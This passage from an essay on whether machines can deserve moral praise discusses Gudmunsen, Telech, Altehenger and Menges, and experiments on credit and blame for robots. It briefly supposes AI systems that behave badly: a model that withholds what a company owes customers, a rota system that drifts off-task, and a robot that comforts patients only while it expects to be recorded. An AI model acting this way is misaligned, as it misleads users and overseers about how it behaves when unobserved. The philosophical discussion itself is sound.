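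On this view, design by evolution or chance doesn't remove autonomy, because neither is an agent. Gudmunsen accepts that if Beth had acquired Ann's values by passing through a freak electrical field, she would be autonomous. But it seems wrong to make credit depend on whether an agent instilled the values. Suppose a company's engineers give one robot a concern for patients, and an electrical fault happens to give another robot the same concern. Both help a fallen patient up because she is hurt. It is hard to believe that only the robot with the electrical fault could deserve credit.

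Gudmunsen's condition also makes some failures more autonomous than successes. Suppose developers want a model to tell customers what the company owes them. One copy learns to do so, but another unexpectedly learns to stay silent. The developers' intentions predict the first copy's behaviour much better than the second's, so those intentions are more plausibly the source of the honest behaviour. If so, the second copy might be to blame for its silence, while the first would get no credit for its honesty. Wolf would come closer to the opposite verdict, since she thinks agents without alternatives can deserve praise more easily than blame.

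Gudmunsen proposes producing autonomous agents by evolving them. Researchers in artificial life already build simulated worlds in which simple organisms reproduce, vary and compete. He hopes that such organisms could first develop simple behaviour that responds to moral reasons, then the psychological capacities found in social animals, and finally the conceptual abilities that allow people to think about morality. He admits that the last stage would be very hard, since only one species on Earth has reached it. Engineers might have to supply some of these abilities, which could make the agents less autonomous.

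The engineers would also have to interfere very little with the agents. If they let only helpful organisms reproduce, that rule would act much like a reward function. Gudmunsen recognizes that much of what engineers now call evolutionary training gives them this kind of control. An agent that evolved without interference might be selfish, since evolution favours whatever reproduces.

Sripada thinks an aim fixed by biology limits an agent as much as one fixed by a designer, so he would not regard evolution as a solution. On the quality-of-will view, an agent would not need to have evolved to deserve credit, because an evolved agent and a designed one would deserve the same credit if they had the same concern for a patient and acted on it in the same way.

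### The designers' share

Even if a machine can deserve credit, its designers often deserve some too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) observes that we can't always judge human actions without considering the tools involved, because artefacts affect which decisions people make and how they make them.

Hakli and Mäkelä think that when a group acts, the ultimate responsibility lies with its members. A group gets its purpose from them and can act only through them. They concede that robots differ in one respect, since a robot can act without continuous human control once it is running. For example, a rescue robot might pull someone from a lake while its designers are asleep.

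John Sullins concludes from this kind of independence that an autonomous robot bears some of the responsibility for what it does, so its programmer can't be solely responsible. A critic writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute objects to his comparison between such robots and service dogs. People shape both for their own ends, but the critic thinks shaping a dog is very different from building a machine. Even if the critic is right, that difference doesn't determine how to divide the credit. Hakli and Mäkelä's later *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) considers whether people and machines could together form a single agent that is responsible for what it does.

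Perhaps we don't need to divide the credit between the designer and the agent. Suppose a teacher shows a boy how to notice when other children are lonely, and years later he befriends a new colleague whom everyone else ignores. The teacher deserves credit for how she taught him, and he deserves credit for befriending his colleague. They did different things, so crediting one doesn't reduce the credit due to the other. Otherwise, people who were raised well would deserve less credit for their good actions.

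Engineers and machines might share credit, the engineers for building something that cares about people and the machine for what it did out of that care. If the machine cared about nothing, only the engineers could deserve moral credit. Their share would also depend on what they foresaw. Someone who designs a good lifebelt deserves credit for making drowning less likely, but she doesn't rescue each swimmer who uses it.

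This view is hardest to defend when a designer plans a particular good deed. Suppose Diana creates Ernie so that he will pull a certain girl out of a river thirty years later. According to Gudmunsen, the philosopher Robyn Repko Waller holds that people deserve less praise for an action if someone else effectively intended them to perform it and intervened to bring it about. Diana does use Ernie to save the girl, as she might have used a rope left on the bank, but Ernie, unlike a rope, jumps in because he wants the girl to live. Diana's plan gives us someone else to praise, but it is less clear why it should make Ernie's concern count for less.

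Designers also need good motives to deserve moral credit. Suppose a company discovers that hospitals pay more for robots that really care about patients, and finds a way to make them. The company is interested in the patients only as a source of income, like the grocer who is honest because it is good for business. If one of its robots sits with a frightened man because he is frightened, perhaps only the robot deserves moral credit.

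## What it would be to praise a machine fittingly

A nurse sees a hospital robot sitting with a frightened man and tells it that it did well. Her praise is fitting if the robot sat with him because he was frightened and it meets any other conditions for moral credit. Whether the praise is also useful depends on its effects, such as whether it makes anyone more likely to comfort the next patient. She may lack the standing to give it if she has spent years walking past frightened patients herself.

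### Deserved praise, useful praise and the right to give it

Praise can have any one of these qualities without the others. A shy man who pulls a child out of a canal deserves praise, but a crowd's applause may embarrass him so much that he hurries past the next accident. A teacher who hopes a boy will share his lunch again may tell him it was kind of him to share, although she knows he just didn't like the food. Her praise may be useful, but it isn't fitting. A woman who has worked with refugees all her life is well placed to praise a colleague for a large gift to a refugee charity, but if he sent the money there by mistake, her praise isn't fitting and won't make him do it again.

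Deserved praise can also come from the wrong person. Telech (2024), in *Standing to praise*, describes Andrei, who campaigns for clean drinking water and has just won approval for a scheme that will supply several communities. His brother Basil has ignored years of invitations to attend a lecture or sign a petition. Now Basil congratulates him warmly, and Andrei is put off. Telech stipulates that Basil means what he says, so insincerity doesn't explain Andrei's reaction. A misleading suggestion that Basil helped doesn't explain it either, because Basil would only make things worse by adding that he had done nothing.

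In his earlier survey of the subject, Telech adds that praise should rest on good evidence. A nurse who calls the robot kind because it has large eyes and a soft voice praises it on the wrong basis, even if it happens to be kind. This condition is hard to meet with machines, because we can seldom be sure of their motives.

Praising one agent can also be unfair to another who deserves praise. If the nurse and the robot calmed the patient together and his family thank only the robot, the nurse has a complaint, even if the robot deserved the thanks. It is less clear that thanking only the nurse would be unfair to the robot. Telech bases this kind of unfairness on people's interest in getting credit for what they do, and the robot may have no such interest.

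### Praise and reward signals

Some philosophers have treated praise as little more than a tool for influencing behaviour. According to Telech, Jack Smart held that to praise a class of actions is to encourage people to do actions of that class, and that we may sometimes have to praise actions we don't approve of. On this view, engineers come close to praising a machine when they reward it. For example, the reward of 3 that the door agent gets for freeing the trapped character makes it more likely to open the door again.

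Telech objects that praising people involves thinking well of them, while rewarding them does not. A man who returns a lost pet only for the advertised reward is entitled to the money, but the owner needn't admire him. A reward signal is even less like praise, because a program can calculate it without anyone forming an opinion of the agent. The door agent gets its full reward of 3 the first time it goes through the door by accident, when it has done nothing to admire.

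Praise can still become part of training. A user who feels grateful to a language model may express real praise by clicking a button to rate its answer. But if the developers use the ratings as rewards, the training procedure receives the same number as it would if she had clicked by accident. If she types her thanks into the conversation instead, the model receives words that it can connect with what it did, even if nobody uses them for training.

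### Which kinds of praise need a response

Telech compares theories of praise using one example. Alicia, who knows immigration law, spends hours helping Bader with his asylum application because he can't afford a lawyer. Bader thinks her generous, feels grateful and cooks her dinner. Her colleague Cleo admires her, tells her so and nominates her for an award. Philosophers disagree about which of these responses count as praise, and Telech allows that there may be several kinds of praise.

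Praise seems to require a favourable attitude as well as a judgment that someone deserves it. On the simplest view, the judgment is enough, so Bader and Cleo can praise Alicia without telling her, and their praise requires nothing from her beyond the action itself. But Satan could also judge that Alicia did the right thing for the right reasons and think her a fool for it, and that doesn't seem to be praise.

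That attitude could be an emotion, such as approval or gratitude. People can feel both privately, so a machine could be a fitting target without ever finding out. But being grateful to someone is different from being grateful that something happened. A patient may be grateful that the robot came, just as he may be grateful that the rain stopped, without being grateful to the robot. Even gratitude to someone isn't always praise. If Alicia had falsified documents to get Bader preferential treatment, he might still feel grateful to her, although she would deserve no praise for cheating the other applicants.

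Praise might also be a change in what people want or intend. For example, Bader may become more willing to trust Alicia and to help her in return. This view has trouble explaining praise for strangers, with whom we have no relationship to improve. But within a relationship, one side can change its intentions without the other noticing, so this kind of praise doesn't need a response either.

Telech is most interested in praise that we address to the person we are praising. He argues that such praise is an invitation to accept credit for her action by valuing it with us. When Bader tells Alicia what her help meant to him, he offers her his view of what she did, and she accepts credit if she values it in those terms too. Telech counts even replies such as "it was nothing" as modest ways of accepting. When we blame someone, by contrast, we demand something of her, such as an apology.

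Addressed praise therefore needs a target that can understand the invitation and value the action, though the praise doesn't always have to reach its target. Telech reports that Coleen Macnamara compares undelivered praise to an unsent email, which still has an addressee. A firefighter praised at his funeral could have accepted the praise while he was alive, and his death in the fire doesn't make him any less praiseworthy. Praise addressed to a machine that could never understand it would lack such an addressee.

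If a user thanks a language model for explaining her mother's diagnosis, it can easily reply that it is glad to have helped. That reply accepts her praise only if the model in some way values having helped her. On the reward theory of desire, a model could want her to understand the diagnosis, and value the fact that she now does, without feeling anything. But if accepting credit requires pride, and pride requires feeling, a model without feelings could at most imitate acceptance. To accept her praise, the model would also need to know what it had done. If she thanks it the next day in a new conversation, and it has no record of the first one, she may have to remind it what it did.

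So a machine could deserve esteem without being able to accept praise, like the dead firefighter, although for a different reason. A machine could also be capable of accepting praise that it didn't deserve. If it understood that someone was praising it for kindness, but knew that it had acted only to get a good rating, it would have to decline the praise to be honest.

### Who could praise a machine

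On Telech's view, Basil lacks standing because people who praise must be committed to the value expressed by the action they praise. Commitment means noticing how the thing they value is faring, having feelings about it, and being motivated to promote it. Basil sincerely believes that clean water matters, but he gives it almost no attention or effort. Telech compares him to a fair-weather fan who turns up to celebrate when the team is winning. When Basil praises Andrei, he offers to host a celebration of something he has done almost nothing to support.

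Telech argues that praise, like blame, requires standing, even though praise doesn't hurt people. Requests don't hurt people either, yet a man who always refuses to help his neighbours loses some of his right to ask them for help. Praise requires standing because, like a request, it calls for a response. If the person praising lacks standing, the person praised may ignore the invitation to respond, though she may also accept it for other reasons, as Andrei might to save his relationship with his brother.

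The company that makes caring robots only because hospitals pay more for them would be in Basil's position if it praised one for its compassion. But if standing matters because it affects whether the target may ignore an invitation, it matters little when the target is a robot that can't accept or refuse one. The nurses could still find the company's praise hollow and decline to join in. If the robot could accept credit, it would have the same complaint as Andrei, and a nurse who cared about frightened patients would be better placed than the company to praise it.

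Ordinary people seem to think it matters who gives the praise. *New Empirical Study on Standing to Praise*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports an experiment in which 504 people read about John, who follows or ignores health advice from his doctor or a friend. Participants accepted praise from both, but gave the doctor more standing to praise (an average of 6.06, against 4.83 for the friend). They accepted blame from the doctor (4.41) but not from the friend (2.75). The difference between doctor and friend depended entirely on who had the standing to give John advice.

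This supports the idea that people distinguish between deserving praise and being the right person to give it. It doesn't test Telech's condition, because the experiment varied the adviser's role, not how much the adviser cared about health. A better test would compare a doctor devoted to her patients' recovery with one who had never cared whether they got better.

### What praise for machines could achieve

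Praising a machine might serve some purpose even if the machine doesn't deserve praise. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) make a similar case for blame and set praise aside. They consider systems that act on something like beliefs and goals. If blaming such systems still serves enough of blame's valuable functions, they argue, we have some reason to do it, though other reasons may outweigh this one.

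Altehenger and Menges's main example is a self-driving car that cares more about getting its customers home quickly than about the safety of pedestrians. By blaming the car, pedestrians can protest, putting it on record that this way of treating them is unacceptable. The car doesn't have to understand, since people also protest against dictators who will never hear them. People who blame the car also show what they stand for and offer solidarity to victims. Blame can also start a conversation about right and wrong. Altehenger and Menges doubt that the systems of the time could take part in one, because they couldn't explain or justify what they did. But people could still learn from discussing the car, as they do from discussing the crimes of slaveholders who died long ago.

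Blame could also change a system's behaviour, if the system learned from it or alerted a supervisor who reprogrammed it. And it could help people manage their relationships with machines. If a system that draws up staff rotas starts searching the internet for deals instead, its users may stop relying on it, much as an employer might take the job away from a careless butler. Altehenger and Menges don't think blame should give machines the suffering they deserve. They doubt that anyone's suffering is good in itself, and that blame could harm a system that has no painful experiences.

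Most of these functions have counterparts in praise. Encouraging good behaviour, for example, is the counterpart of changing bad behaviour, and it doesn't require the machine to deserve anything. But engineers can usually encourage a machine more directly with a reward signal, and they should encourage whatever they want it to repeat, including lucky successes. Praising the robot could also start useful conversations. Nurses who discuss why it stayed with the man may become better at noticing fear in quiet patients, whether or not the robot noticed the man's fear.

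The natural counterpart of protest is celebration, which Telech mentions as another possible function of praise. The hospital's staff could celebrate that a frightened man had company all night. As long as they are celebrating what happened to the patient, the robot doesn't need to respond or deserve credit. If they celebrate the robot's compassion, they are mistaken unless it has some. Protest is easier to keep accurate, because pedestrians can truthfully say that the car's priorities are unacceptable even if the car has no concept of a pedestrian.

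Praise seems to be a less trustworthy signal than blame. Altehenger and Menges point out that blame is often almost automatic, which makes it hard to fake. Praise is easier to fake because it takes little effort and usually pleases people. In Telech's example, a chief executive publicly calls his badly paid employees heroes, although he could improve their precarious working conditions. When a company praises its own robot for kindness, the signal is even weaker because the praise is also an advertisement.

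Praise could help people manage their relationships with machines by marking an increase in trust. A hospital that thought well of its robot might let it work alone at night. Praise of this kind requires only that the robot be dependable. But if people give a machine undeserved credit for good motives, they may trust it in the wrong situations. A robot that comforts patients only because it expects someone to review the recordings may stop when the camera breaks.

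Giving agents the credit they are due is the only function of praise that always requires desert. It is the counterpart of retribution but easier to accept, because people who doubt that the guilty should suffer can still think it good that kind people are thanked. If praise must benefit its target to serve this function, the robot must also be able to benefit. Thanks might benefit a robot that wanted recognition for what it had done, but not one that wanted only the patient's comfort, which it had already achieved.

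Praising machines also differs morally from blaming them. Blaming innocent people is usually unfair to them because blame hurts. Altehenger and Menges argue that this objection seems not to apply to machines, so we may have good reason to blame them even if they aren't blameworthy. The objection is weak against undeserved praise even when the recipient is a person. A better objection to praising a machine is that it can wrong other people, by misleading them about what the machine is like or by taking credit from those who earned it.

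Altehenger and Menges consider a similar worry, that blaming a car could help its manufacturer escape blame. They answer that this risk may sometimes outweigh the reason to blame the car, but that sometimes nobody else is to blame, and sometimes a victim needs support immediately and the real culprit isn't there. The last point is weaker for praise, because praising a machine is rarely urgent. The worry may also be greater for praise, because a manufacturer can profit from the public's affection for its robot but has little to gain from the public's anger at its car.

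None of this makes undeserved praise fitting. Altehenger and Menges themselves think that blaming a system is fully appropriate only if it is blameworthy, and we should say the same about praise. The teacher's good reason for telling the boy that he was kind doesn't make him kind.

### Experiments on credit for machines

People seem willing to praise machines, whether or not machines deserve it. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites earlier research in which people readily saw AI systems as worthy of blame, punishment and praise, though they didn't always judge these systems as they would judge a human. To measure the difference for praise, researchers could tell two groups about the same good deed, telling one that a person did it and the other that a machine did, and ask how much praise the agent deserves.

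Shepherd (2014), in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, ran a similar experiment but compared one kind of machine with another. He asked 179 people to imagine machines that look, talk and act just like humans. One of them, Sal, sees a man leave his wallet in a coffee shop, and returns it in some versions and steals it in others. Half the versions described the machines as conscious, and the other half described them as having no feelings or experiences and not consciously deliberating.

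Participants then rated statements on a six-point scale, including whether Sal acted of his own free will and whether he deserved praise or blame. Average agreement that he acted freely was 4.98 for the conscious machine and 2.97 for the other. The effect was large (partial eta squared = 0.34), with consciousness accounting for about a third of the variation that the experiment's other factors didn't explain. Whether Sal returned the wallet or stole it made no significant difference. Shepherd says answers to the other statements about Sal's conduct closely followed the same pattern, but he gives no separate figures for praise.

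Studies comparing machines with humans have often asked about something other than praise. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants rated an AI system's choice in a dilemma as less moral than a human's (53.13 versus 61.68 on average). The effect was small (partial eta squared of 0.024), and ratings of how permissible or wrong the choices were did not differ significantly. Dilemmas are also a poor guide to how people would judge a simple good deed, because there are moral objections to either choice.

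*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* compared a robot pilot with a human pilot in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants thought the action was about equally wrong whichever pilot did it, but they held the robot less responsible. The gap was 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. The robot's average responsibility rating was still above the midpoint of the scale. If praise followed this pattern, people would think a robot's kindness to a patient was as good as a nurse's, but give the robot less credit for it. That is only a guess, because people don't always assign praise the way they assign blame.

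These experiments can show what people count as a reason for giving credit, but not that a machine deserves it. Shepherd's participants learned from the story whether Sal was conscious, but nobody can tell a real patient whether a real robot is. People can also agree and be wrong, as the grocer's customers would be if they all admired his honesty.

Still, the results have some weight. Shepherd thinks philosophers who depart from ordinary opinion about responsibility should be able to say why, though he doesn't think that opinion decides which theory is true. Semler, who argues that an agent without feelings could be responsible, would therefore need to explain why most of Shepherd's participants seem to disagree.

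She could point out that the experiment's story about the unfeeling Sal removed conscious deliberation along with feeling, so participants may have concluded that he never decided to return the wallet. More than a quarter of those who read about him also didn't agree that such a machine made sense. A fairer test of her view would use a story in which Sal weighed his reasons carefully but felt nothing. The story would also need to specify his reasons. In one version, Sal could return the wallet because the man would need it, and in another to get a reward. If participants praised him equally in both, they would be responding to the good deed and not to its moral worth.
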